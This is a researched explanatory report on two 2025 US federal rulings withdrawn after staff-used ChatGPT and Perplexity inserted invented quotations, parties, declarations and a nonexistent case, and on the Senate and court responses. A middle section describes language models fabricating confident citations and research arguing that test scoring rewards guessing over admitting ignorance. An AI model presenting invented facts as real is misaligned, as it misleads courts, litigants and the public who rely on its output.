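# AI-generated errors in two US federal rulings of 2025, and how the Senate and the courts responded

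## How a federal ruling is drafted, checked and corrected

In July 2025 two federal trial judges withdrew rulings that contained false material. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion on June 30 in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued an order on July 20 that paused a state law against diversity programs in public schools. Lawyers pointed out invented quotations in Neals's opinion and nonexistent parties and testimony in Wingate's order. On July 23 Neals withdrew the opinion and Wingate replaced the order. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes how Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the committee's chair, wrote to both judges on October 6 to ask about AI. In replies that Grassley's office released on October 23, both judges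 said that staff had used AI and that the rulings had skipped the usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (2025). The staff used ChatGPT in New Jersey and Perplexity in Mississippi, both of which are generative AI, software that produces new text in answer to a request.

Neither ruling decided who won the case. Neals denied a motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end a lawsuit early because the complaint, even if everything in it is true, gives the plaintiff no legal claim. The suit therefore went on. Wingate issued a temporary restraining order (TRO), a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until the court can hear both sides. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which appears in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, lets a judge issue a TRO before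 the other side knows about the request only if sworn facts show immediate and irreparable harm. An order issued that way lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to more time.

### From research to the docket

Federal rulings are prepared in chambers, the judge's office. The staff there includes law clerks (lawyers who research cases and draft rulings for the judge), assistants and sometimes student interns. No statute defines a law clerk's duties; the judge decides them. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), no two judges use their clerks in quite the same way. The Center is the federal courts' research and education agency, and its handbook is advice, so the routine described here is the recommended one, and a given chambers may do less.

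Research starts with the briefs, the two sides' written arguments. The clerk reads the cited opinions in full, separates what each court decided from its passing remarks, and runs the cases through a citator, a database service that shows whether later courts have overruled or questioned them. Interns can share this work. A writing guide for interns and clerks from Georgetown Law (2025) treats the memo that prepares a judge for a hearing as work for either, and tells both to verify the parties' positions and look for authority that the parties missed. The handbook tells clerks to stop and call the court librarian after fifteen minutes of searching online without success. That advice works only if the clerk can tell that the search has failed, which is often not apparent with a chatbot.

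A clerk usually writes the first draft. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, told the ABA Journal for *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?* that most judges work this way, after talking through each issue so that the clerk knows how they want to rule. Trial judges spend too much of their day in the courtroom to write every first draft. Some judges want a source for each statement of fact, such as a page of a deposition (testimony under oath before trial). When a clerk takes a fact from a lawyer's brief, the handbook advises checking the lawyer's citation before copying it. It also warns that clerks who reuse old orders as templates can forget to change all the details, an error that was possible long before ChatGPT.

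The next step is cite checking, which means confirming that each cited source exists, says what the draft quotes and supports the point made. The Federal Judicial Center's handbook suggests giving the last draft to a clerk who did not write it, since a fresh reader catches more. That clerk compares the case title with the official record, checks factual statements against the original transcripts and documents, not the briefs, and proofreads quoted testimony word for word. For the final proofreading, the handbook recommends that one person read the text aloud, including punctuation, while another follows the master copy. Software now does part of the checking. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) both wrote that their clerks use a cite-checking tool that includes AI and verify its output.

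The judge reviews and edits the draft, decides whether it is right, and signs it. The signed order goes to the clerk of court, who runs the court's administration and is not a law clerk. A docket clerk in that office enters the order on the docket, the official list of everything filed or ordered in a case, and the office notifies the lawyers. These are record-keeping jobs. If an early draft reaches the docket by mistake, as both judges said happened, it looks like a finished ruling to anyone outside the court.

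A judge is responsible for a ruling even if someone else drafted it. Five judges and a professor write in their guidelines, *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), that judges are "solely responsible" for their decisions and that a human should verify any work done with AI. Scheindlin takes the same view of work by law clerks. A court's chief judge assigns cases and supervises staff but has no authority over how another judge decides a case.

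The Judicial Conference, a body of senior federal judges under the Chief Justice, sets national policy for the federal courts. Its members are the chief judges of the courts of appeals, one district judge from each regional circuit, and the chief judge of the Court of International Trade. It normally meets twice a year, and its committees do most of the preparation. Congress gave it little direct power. Its influence comes largely from supervising the Administrative Office (AO), the agency that has handled the federal courts' budget, statistics and other administration since 1939. Judge Robert Conrad directed the AO in 2025, when it passed the two judges' replies on to Grassley (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025).

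### Why a language model invents quotations

ChatGPT and Perplexity both rely on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A model writes by making that prediction repeatedly. When asked for a quotation about corporate fraud, it can produce a sentence that sounds like a judge wrote it because it has learned what such sentences look like, even without a particular court opinion to quote from. False content that generative AI presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

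A language model can learn grammar and the layout of a legal citation because both follow patterns. It has more trouble with whether a court in a little-known case granted or denied a motion, because no pattern gives the answer and both words fit the sentence equally well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes these errors as a classification problem. If a model cannot tell incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure in training will lead it to produce some incorrect statements.

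Training could still teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models discourages this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always gives a better average score. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. Kalai and colleagues therefore call for changes to the scoring of the main tests.

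Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, which adds to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. The paper notes that even a test that gives partial credit for uncertainty can rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with small fabrications.

How far developers can fix this is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof gives no error rate for ordinary legal questions. However, the 2026 paper also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model that can estimate this well enough could flag a doubtful quotation.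 In February 2025, a few months before the two rulings, Dixon and colleagues knew of no generative AI tool that had fully solved the problem.

Tools like Perplexity, which search the web before answering, only partly prevent these errors. The software finds passages, or takes documents that the user supplies, and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with that text available, but it still does so by prediction. The search may return a news story about a case instead of the opinion, or a fragment that leaves out the outcome. Even with the right document, the model may fill a gap with what such documents usually contain. A link next to a sentence shows where the software looked, but the linked page may not support the sentence.

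Wingate wrote that the law clerk used Perplexity to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket". The task was therefore to summarize real filings, but the order still included people and statements from outside the case. Wingate did not say which of the errors came from the tool.

### Three checks that catch different errors

It is easy to say that someone should "check the citations" and mean only the quickest part of the job. There are three separate questions here:

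1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the quoted words?
3. Does the record of the case support the stated fact?

Take an invented example. A clerk is drafting a ruling in a lawsuit by shareholders of a medical device company, Norwell, and an AI tool supplies this passage:

> In *Harker v. Belden Instruments*, the court denied the motion to dismiss and called the executives' silence "a choice, not an oversight." Norwell's chief executive likewise told investors that the factory "had passed every inspection." (Complaint, paragraph 41.)

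The clerk finds *Harker* in a legal database, with the right court and year. But a search of the opinion for "a choice, not an oversight" finds nothing, and the last page shows that the court granted the motion. Paragraph 41 of the complaint is about the factory's lease, and the chief executive's statement appears nowhere in the case.

Checking that *Harker* exists takes seconds, but checking the quotation requires opening the opinion. Whoever does so should also read enough to see how the case was decided and whether it supports the point. The chief executive's statement is the error most likely to be missed, because it can't be checked in a database of published opinions. Someone has to open the complaint or, for a TRO, perhaps the sworn statements that the plaintiffs filed with their request. A draft that has passed the quick test also looks more reliable than it is. Dixon and colleagues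 warn of "automation bias", the habit of trusting a computer's answer without validating it, and a real case name at the top of a paragraph seems likely to trigger it.

### How a court corrects a ruling

Sometimes a higher court corrects a ruling. On June 30, 2025, the date of Neals's opinion, the Court of Appeals of Georgia vacated a state trial court's order in a divorce case that relied on nonexistent cases. Judge Watkins (2025) wrote the opinion, *Shahid v. Esaam*. A federal trial judge can also correct a ruling without waiting for an appeal, and two of the rules in the University of Iowa's *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)* are the most relevant here.

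Under Rule 60(a), a judge may correct clerical mistakes and mistakes "arising from oversight or omission" at any time, even without a request or notice to the parties. Once an appeal is pending, the appeals court must give permission. The typical case is a slip between what the judge decided and what was written, such as a missing zero in an award of damages. The limits are fairly strict. In *Warner v. City of Bay St. Louis*, a 1976 decision of the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, one side argued that an interest rate of 6 percent instead of 8 was a mere oversight. The court noted that nobody claimed the trial judge had meant to write 8, and held that Rule 60(a) does not cover errors that affect the parties' substantial rights.

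Rule 54(b) is much broader. It lets a court revise a decision that leaves part of the case unresolved "at any time" before final judgment, even if the error is not clerical. This includes the denial of a motion to dismiss, because the case continues after it. If a judge issues a TRO without notice, the other side can also ask the judge under Rule 65 to modify or dissolve it on two days' notice, or less if the court allows.

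So both judges had ample power to change what they had issued, and that power depends little on whether an invented quotation counts as "clerical", the word Wingate used for the errors in the July 20 order. The label does matter a good deal for what the public learns, because a judge doesn't need to explain a missing zero but probably does need to explain a witness who doesn't exist.

A court can replace an opinion by filing a new version under its own date, marked as amended or corrected, with a statement of what changed. The original stays on the docket with a note directing readers to the replacement. Rules 54(b) and 60(a) do not require any of this, and Wingate wrote that no policy governs the marking of corrected opinions. Grassley (2025) asked Neals why the new opinion had no "CORRECTED" notation and whether the judge would put the original back on the docket.

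Both judges said they took the original down because somebody might rely on it, especially a person without a lawyer. That concern has some merit, but removal comes too late for anyone who has already read the ruling. By the time Neals withdrew the CorMedix opinion, shareholders in a lawsuit involving another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited it as persuasive precedent, according to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes*. A reader who follows that citation to an empty docket entry can tell that something went wrong, but not what. A withdrawal notice across the top of the original would warn the reader and keep the errors visible.

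## Finding and correcting the errors in the two rulings

### The CorMedix opinion

CorMedix developed DefenCath, a liquid that sits in a catheter between uses to prevent infections. Shareholders sued in 2021. They accuse the company and six executives of misleading investors about the drug's chances of approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The complaint, as Neals (2025) summarized it in *Levon v. CorMedix Inc*, alleges that an audit for CorMedix found that its Spanish manufacturer would never pass an FDA inspection, and that the company went ahead without telling investors. The FDA rejected the drug in 2021 and 2022. Each time the company announced a rejection, its shares lost more than half their value.

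A 1995 federal law makes such suits hard to start by requiring the complaint to give specific facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter, the legal term for an intent to deceive. When CorMedix asked Neals to dismiss the case, one of the main questions was whether the shareholders' complaint met this requirement, and most of the false material concerned that question.

Neals denied the motion on June 30, 2025. On July 22 Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix at the firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, sent the judge a letter about errors in the opinion. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists them, beginning with three cases whose outcomes were wrong:

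| Case | Description in the June 30 opinion | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Dang v. Amarin* (2024) | The court applied the "core operations doctrine", which asks courts to assume that a company knew of problems with its main products | The court rejected the shareholders' arguments under the doctrine and dismissed the complaint |
| *In re Intelligroup* (2007) | Executives made false statements by signing certifications while they knew of serious failures in internal controls | The court dismissed the suit and did not infer knowledge from the certifications |
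| *Stichting Pensioenfonds v. Verizon* | Access to internal emails and memos supported a finding of scienter | The court granted the motion to dismiss and did not discuss emails or memos |

*Dang* and *Intelligroup* are decisions of Neals's own court. *Stichting* probably is too, although the June 30 opinion placed it in New York.

Lichtman also listed five quotations that do not appear in the cases cited for them. One was "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive," which would help shareholders who can't show that executives sold stock before the bad news. The opinion also wrongly attributed the phrase "classic evidence of scienter" to *Dang*, a case whose outcome it had misstated. Above the Law noted that the cited cases seemed to be real and that the conclusions of law were not necessarily wrong. Checking only whether the cases existed would therefore have revealed few of the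 errors.

The opinion also attributed two quotations to the defendants that the shareholders had not alleged. It said that CorMedix's chief executive, Joseph Todisco, had claimed that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", and that CorMedix had announced in October 2019 that it had "all necessary controls and processes" in place for approval. These are arguably the worst errors on the list, because a securities fraud case is about what the defendants told investors. The complaint alleges that Todisco answered "yes, yes" when someone at a 2022 conference asked whether the company had addressed all the FDA's questions. The invented Todisco quotation is similar enough that a reader who knew the case only roughly might not have questioned it.

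Every error on Lichtman's list favored the shareholders. One would expect this if somebody had asked a chatbot to support a decision already made, but Neals has not published what the intern asked ChatGPT.

Other lawyers had noticed the errors before Lichtman. Earlier in July, lawyers in the Outlook Therapeutics case, where shareholders had cited the opinion, objected that it contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies", Above the Law reported. The shareholders' lawyers then told Bloomberg Law that they would withdraw the citation, according to the ABA Journal. But a filing in another lawsuit does not automatically reach the judge who wrote the opinion, and Neals's chambers apparently learned of the problem only from Lichtman's letter.

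In the letter, Lichtman wrote that CorMedix was not seeking reconsideration of the ruling and left it to Neals to consider "whether amendment or any other action should be taken". The next day Neals issued a text order, a short entry typed directly into the docket. According to Grassley (2025), he described the opinion and its accompanying order as "entered in error", told the clerk of court to remove both, and promised a new ruling.

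Neals issued the 60-page ruling on August 19, again denying the motion to dismiss. The early pages cite *Dang* and *Intelligroup* again, but for different points. A footnote cites *Dang* on how to present a very long list of alleged statements, and *Intelligroup* is cited for the rule that silence is not fraud unless the company had a duty to speak.

The unchanged result is some evidence that the false material did not decide the motion, but not strong evidence, because the same judge ruled both times and CorMedix had not asked for a different outcome.

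Grassley and Neals later disagreed about whether the new opinion acknowledged the old one. Grassley wrote that it "made no mention" of the withdrawn decision, its removal, the errors or any steps to remedy them. Neals (2025) pointed to note 13 on page 10, where he had written that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" on June 30 and had since withdrawn it. Grassley was therefore wrong about the decision and its removal. But the note, a single sentence with a reference to the text order, does not mention invented quotations or a remedy. Someone who read only note 13 would probably think that the court had released an unfinished draft too early, not that the draft contained false statements.

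Law360's page for the case, *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation*, lists no story after its August 20, 2025, report on the new ruling.

### The Mississippi restraining order

Mississippi's House Bill 1193 took effect on July 1, 2025. It bans diversity offices and compulsory diversity training in public schools, colleges and universities. It also forbids these institutions from endorsing any of the "divisive concepts" it lists, such as the idea that one race is inherently superior to another. Institutions that break the law can lose state funds. Teachers, students, parents and several organizations sued in June, arguing that the law was vague and violated their freedom of speech.

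Sources give the case two names. It began as *Mississippi Association of Educators v. Board of Trustees of State Institutions of Higher Learning*, and Duke Law's *Mississippi Association of Educators v. Board of Trustees* still uses that name. The plaintiffs later amended their complaint to sue state officials, both sides agreed to drop the institutions, and the educators' association asked to leave the case. Wingate's August 18 order, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025), uses the current name, with Attorney General Lynn Fitch as the first defendant. The docket number is 3:25-cv-00417 under both names.

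Wingate heard both sides on June 24 and issued the TRO on Sunday, July 20. A federal appeals court later went through that order, and Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports what it found:

- Eleven of the named plaintiffs had never been parties. They included the Mississippi Library Association, Mississippi Votes and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University.
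- Nobody had sued two of the named defendants, the commissioner of higher education and the state superintendent of education.
- Four phrases that the order quoted from House Bill 1193 are not in it: "race or sex stereotyping", "race or sex scapegoating", "critical race theory" and "institutional bias".
- The order cited declarations, which are sworn written statements, from four people who do not appear in the record and, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist".
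- Three universities had supposedly canceled diversity programs already because of the law. The record had no evidence of this.

The order also stated that Jackson State had told faculty not to discuss gender theory or certain interpretations of history. The state's lawyers found no support for that in the evidence or the complaint, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*.

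The changes of parties in June and July might explain an outdated name, but not the inclusion of a library association that had never been involved. The other errors concerned the questions Wingate had to decide. Whether a law is too vague depends on its exact words. The missing declarations and the supposedly canceled programs looked like evidence of the irreparable harm that a TRO requires.

Lawyers on both sides quickly noticed the errors. On July 22 the attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and filed a motion to clarify or correct the order (Corder, 2025, *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi’s anti-DEI law*). The plaintiffs did not oppose the motion, even though the order was in their favor. Wingate granted it on July 23 in a text order that ended "NO FURTHER WRITTEN ORDER SHALL FOLLOW", and a corrected TRO replaced the original.

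The replacement order has a filing stamp of July 20 and a signature dated July 22, and it was docketed on July 23. The stamp matters most because it makes the corrected text look like the order Wingate originally issued. Grassley (2025) wrongly says that Wingate replaced the order after the concerns "received media scrutiny". The earliest news story about the errors that Grassley cites is from July 28, five days after the replacement.

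That story, *AI ruling?* (Vance and Bose, 2025), also showed that the correction was incomplete. The new order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a supposed 1974 federal appeals decision that the reporters could not find and that does not exist. The state's July 22 motion had focused on the parties, the statute and the evidence, and it seems nobody in chambers took it as a reason to check everything else.

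On July 28 the state asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket and explain how the errors had happened. In the motion, its lawyers argued that news reports had repeated the false parts and that readers could no longer compare them with the order. Vance and Bose (2025) report in *Did federal judge use AI to write order?* that the lawyers also argued that an appeal was likely and the appeals court would need a complete record.

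Wingate refused on August 1, writing that "no further explanation is warranted," according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He attributed the problems to clerical errors, which Rule 60(a) lets a judge correct, and noted that neither side had asked to dissolve or modify the TRO. The report about *Cousins* had come out four days before his order.

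### Were the errors clerical?

The label fits some of the errors better than others. A judge who grants a TRO to "the plaintiffs" presumably means the people who sued, so replacing the wrong names makes the text match the decision, which is more or less what Rule 60(a) is for. The label fits the declarations much less well. If a judge finds a risk of harm partly because four people swore to it, and those people are not in the record, then the mistake is in the decision as well as the text.

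Wingate's best argument is that the result did not change, because the state was under the same restrictions before and after July 23. Wingate explained in October that "clerical" referred to a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the core legal reasoning. Failing to check a draft is an oversight in ordinary English, and Rule 60(a) covers oversights. But *Warner* excludes errors that affect substantial rights. A statewide order against enforcing a law affects the substantial rights of everyone involved, and the facts that supposedly justified it are not clerical details.

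In practice, the label mainly served as a reason not to explain. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Vance and Bose that a judge can demand an explanation from a lawyer but not the reverse. Frohock thought the public would probably never learn what had happened "unless an appellate court demands it", but a senator asked before any appellate court did.

### The injunction and the appeal

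Wingate extended the TRO by 14 days on August 1 and held a hearing on August 5 and 6 about a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the lawsuit. A sociology professor, a doctoral student and a law professor testified for the plaintiffs, and the state called no witnesses. On August 18 Wingate granted the injunction against parts of the law.

The injunction therefore had live testimony behind it, unlike the TRO. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi still reaffirmed its earlier holding on standing, meaning whether the plaintiffs had a sufficient personal stake to sue, and cited two pages of the TRO. The August 18 order mentions twice that Wingate had "corrected" the TRO, but not what was wrong with it.

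Fitch appealed in September 2025 to the Fifth Circuit, the court that decided *Warner*, and the injunction stayed in force during the appeal. At oral argument, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. This is hard to tell from a written ruling, particularly when one person drafted it and another signed it.

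On October 22, 2026, the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Judge Jerry Smith's opinion refers to "extraordinarily grave errors". Smith pointed out that *Cousins* remained in the corrected order and criticized the removal of the original TRO. He also wrote that the district court, or "perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda".

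That accusation deserves some caution, because an invented citation shows that nobody checked it but does not show what the judge wanted the law to be. Only one other judge, Kurt Engelhardt, joined the full opinion. The third, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case. The majority also faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedents, so the invented material was not the only reason for vacating the injunction.

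The panel imposed no sanction. It left the new judge to decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional and gave about ten pages of instructions on how to read the law. Bates (2026) reported in *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* that the blocked parts could take effect in the meantime. The plaintiffs could still ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

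### How long the false rulings stood

Both original rulings came off the docket on July 23, 2025. Neals's CorMedix opinion had been there for 23 days and Wingate's Mississippi order for 3. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. A lawyer in the Mississippi case would immediately notice that the order listed plaintiffs who were not part of the case. Most of the errors in the CorMedix opinion were about other lawsuits, so finding them required checking the cited decisions. The shareholders had won and had little reason to do that.

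News of the original order spread in the three days before it was corrected. On July 21 the Associated Press (2025) reported that Wingate had cited instances of the law already having an impact. The corrected version still cited *Cousins* when the Fifth Circuit ruled 15 months later.

The public could still find both originals, but only as attachments to other filings. On the CorMedix docket, the entries for June 30 now read "See Text Order", but a copy of the opinion remained at entry 123 because Lichtman had attached it to the July 22 letter. In Mississippi, according to the July 20 entry, a new order replaced the old one, and the original is an exhibit to a motion at entry 58. The clerks' offices also keep copies off the public docket. Smith wrote that the Fifth Circuit was "grateful" and "lucky" that the state had attached the original, because Wingate had removed it from public access.

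## What Senator Grassley asked and what the judges answered

A judge can order a lawyer who cites invented cases to explain how it happened. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing vouches that it has a basis in fact and law, and judges can punish a lawyer whose filing lacks one. Grassley gave the example of *Lewis v. Entergy Mississippi*, a case assigned to Wingate. In September 2025, Magistrate Judge Andrew Harris made a lawyer in that case explain under oath how citations to nonexistent authorities had got into a brief. A month earlier, Wingate had refused to explain the errors in the restraining order.

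Rule 11 does not apply to judges, as Christina Frohock, the Miami law professor, pointed out in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*. Frohock called the judges' code of conduct "largely aspirational". None of the other ways to hold a federal judge to account was sure to produce an explanation.

### Appeals, complaints, impeachment and oversight

An appeal can undo a ruling and, as in Mississippi, move the case to another judge, but only if someone brings one and the rules allow it. CorMedix could not appeal right away because a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss usually has to wait until the case ends. Courts can also reduce a judge's workload. According to Law360, the Fifth Circuit took an earlier lawsuit against Entergy away from Wingate in 2016 for slow rulings, and the next year a chief judge stopped new civil cases from going to him because of a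 backlog.

Anyone can file a misconduct complaint under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act. It goes to the chief judge of the regional circuit, who can dismiss it or appoint a committee to investigate. A council of judges can then censure the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, according to *Annals of Trumpitan Judge Emil Bove* (2025), which covers a complaint against a different judge. A chief judge can also start the process. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit's chief judge, Priscilla Richman, filed a complaint against Texas judge David Jones, who resigned days later, the Texas Observer reported.

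The main limit on misconduct complaints is that they cannot challenge whether a ruling was correct. Chief Judge Chagares of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, applied that limit to an unrelated employment case in *In re: Complaint of Judicial Misconduct or Disability* (2025). A complaint that a judge relied on a false quotation might therefore fail, but a complaint that a judge issued a ruling without reading it could have a better chance because it concerns conduct. Bruce Green, who teaches legal ethics at Fordham University, told Law360 that a judge who cites nonexistent decisions is not being "competent and diligent", as the ethical canons require. He still thought discipline over a single instance "highly unlikely".

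No complaint against Neals or Wingate over these rulings is publicly known. This is weak evidence that nobody filed one, because published orders often don't name the judge. Chagares refers only to a "Subject Judge", and a Fifth Circuit Judicial Council memorandum in another unrelated case does much the same.

Removing a federal judge by impeachment takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate. The Washington Times (2025) raised the possibility of impeachment in August and called it "a stretch". Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told the newspaper that publicity is often more effective.

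A Senate committee can ask questions, hold hearings and propose laws, but it cannot change a ruling or discipline a judge. Grassley justified the inquiry by citing the Judiciary Committee's authority over federal court matters and the rights of the people who appear in those courts. He also argued in his letters that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings are binding. Grassley had not issued a subpoena, as News From The States noted, so the judges had no legal duty to reply.

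### The questions and the replies

Grassley wrote to both judges on October 6, 2025, and asked for answers by October 13. Neals replied on October 20 and Wingate (2025) on October 21. Both addressed their letters to Robert Conrad, the AO's director, and asked him to pass the answers on. The AO handles the judiciary's relations with Congress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025). Conrad forwarded the replies to Grassley on October 21 and sent an identical letter to Richard Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat.

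The table follows the eight questions to Neals. Wingate received the same ones, adapted to the Mississippi case, plus a ninth.

| Grassley's question | Neals's answer | Wingate's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did anyone use generative AI or another automated tool on either version of the ruling, and how? | A law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research, against chambers policy and the school's policy | A law clerk used Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to summarize public material on the docket |
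| 2. Did anyone enter confidential information? | The intern had no access to any | The clerk entered none |
| 3. Who drafted and reviewed the ruling before its release? | Drafts normally go through several levels of review, but this one did not | The same |
| 4. What caused each error, and which checks missed it? | "Human error": the release of an early draft | "A lapse in human oversight": the posting of an early draft |
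| 5. Why did you remove the original, and will you put it back? | People might have relied on it; no direct answer about putting it back | People might have relied on it; it will not go back |
| 6. Why does the new version not mention the old one or carry a "CORRECTED" label? | Note 13 mentions the old one; no answer about the label | No policy requires a label, and the docket shows the replacement |
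| 7. What have you changed in chambers? | A written AI ban and stricter review | Review by a second clerk, and printed copies of cited cases |
| 8. May litigants use AI in their filings? | No rule or preference | No rule in chambers, and no local rule yet |

Part of Neals's account was already public. Over the summer, an unnamed person had told Reuters that a "temporary assistant" used AI and that the opinion went out before review. Grassley quoted this in his letter and asked about temporary assistants. Neals confirmed the story, named the tool, and disclosed the ban, which he had previously given to staff only by word of mouth.

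Wingate did not say whether his clerk had broken any rule. The Washington Times (2025) reported in October that his office had no rules about generative AI, but Wingate wrote only that it had none for litigants. Both judges said they had taken appropriate action over their staff members' conduct, but neither said what action.

The ninth question, which only Wingate received, was probably the hardest. Grassley asked how Wingate distinguished his own "clerical" mistakes from the false citations in *Lewis*, for which the lawyer had to submit a sworn explanation. Wingate answered only that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information, and did not mention *Lewis*. That definition does little to distinguish the two, because a lawyer who pastes in a chatbot's citations without checking them has also failed to confirm information.

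Parts of the two letters are nearly identical. Each judge described his ruling as "an early draft that had not gone through the standard review process" and "a draft that should have never been docketed". Their passages on cite-checking software, the docket's "transparency" and "chronology", and litigants' use of AI also match closely. Neither judge explained the similarity. The agreement between the letters is therefore weaker evidence of what happened than if each judge had described the events in his own words.

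### What the judges left unanswered

Neither judge said whether he had read the draft of his ruling before it was issued. The Washington Times noted in October that both had signed their rulings. A judge may have signed a draft without reading it closely, or a staff member may have filed it with an electronic signature the judge had not approved. The judges' answers are consistent with either explanation.

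They also did not say who sent the drafts to the docket or why that person thought they were ready. The CorMedix opinion was public for 22 days before Lichtman's letter. If a review was still due, somebody in chambers would probably have noticed in that time that the case already had a ruling. Wingate wrote that the mistake was to post a draft "instead of a final one", which suggests that a final version existed on July 20. If so, chambers could have posted it once the state complained. But the replacement has a signature dated July 22 and still cites *Cousins*, the case that does not exist.

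Grassley had asked for the cause of each misstatement, but each judge gave a single explanation for all of them. An accidental release explains why the usual checks did not catch the errors, but not how each error got into the draft. Legal research with ChatGPT could easily produce wrong case outcomes and false quotations from judges, but it is a less obvious source of the words the opinion attributed to CorMedix and its chief executive. Similarly, using Perplexity only to summarize the docket should not have introduced four unknown witnesses.

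Grassley's first question also covered the replacement rulings, but neither judge said whether staff had used generative AI on them. The omission matters more in the Mississippi case because of *Cousins*.

Green doubted the judges' shared explanation. He asked Bloomberg Law whether it was "just an incredible coincidence" that two judges had accidentally released drafts and that both drafts misused AI. A less suspicious possibility is that the public mostly hears about accidental releases with obvious errors, because nobody complains when an unreviewed draft happens to be accurate. If so, unreviewed drafts reach the docket more often than anyone knows, which also worries Green.

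Above the Law's *Judges Admit the Obvious, Concede AI Used for Hallucinated Opinions* (2025) criticized the judges for not saying whether they use any AI products on purpose beyond their cite-checking tool. Other courts might have learned something from the answer.

### Is it enough to blame staff?

When Grassley released the replies on October 23, he commended the judges for acknowledging their mistakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* also quotes him warning against "laziness, apathy or overreliance on artificial assistance".

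He was harsher in a speech on the Senate floor on October 27 (Congressional Record, 2025). According to the prepared text in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley said that blaming an intern or a clerk helps explain what happened but "ultimately doesn't matter". A lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal, and judges put their names on their orders as lawyers do on their filings. In the same speech, Grassley criticized the judges for refusing to accept responsibility and thanked them for "finally" accepting it. These remarks are consistent if the criticism was about the months before the letters.

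Wingate wrote that it was his job to ensure the veracity of the cases in his opinions, and Neals also wrote of his "judicial responsibility" for accuracy. But Neals called the experience "unforeseeable", which is hard to accept because he had already banned generative AI in his chambers. He presumably saw the risk and trusted a spoken rule to prevent it. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who helped write the guidelines with Dixon, said that student assistants may have learned to write with generative AI and may assume that chambers allow it.

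Stephen Gillers, a law professor at New York University, told Bloomberg Law that a judge should read every case the judge cites, whether it came from AI or from a clerk. That would have caught the misstated outcomes in the CorMedix opinion, as well as *Cousins*, but not the invented statements attributed to CorMedix or the missing declarations in Mississippi, which required checking each case's own record. Reading every cited case would also take a lot of time, which trial judges lack, as Scheindlin told the ABA Journal.

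Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a database of AI hallucinations in court cases, sees workload as the underlying cause. He told The Washington Times that as long as judges have this much to do, they will keep delegating to clerks, AI or both. Josh Blackman, a law professor, expects judges who already delegate most of their work to check little of it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, he advised anyone who loses a ruling to search it for hallucinations, since this costs less than an appeal.

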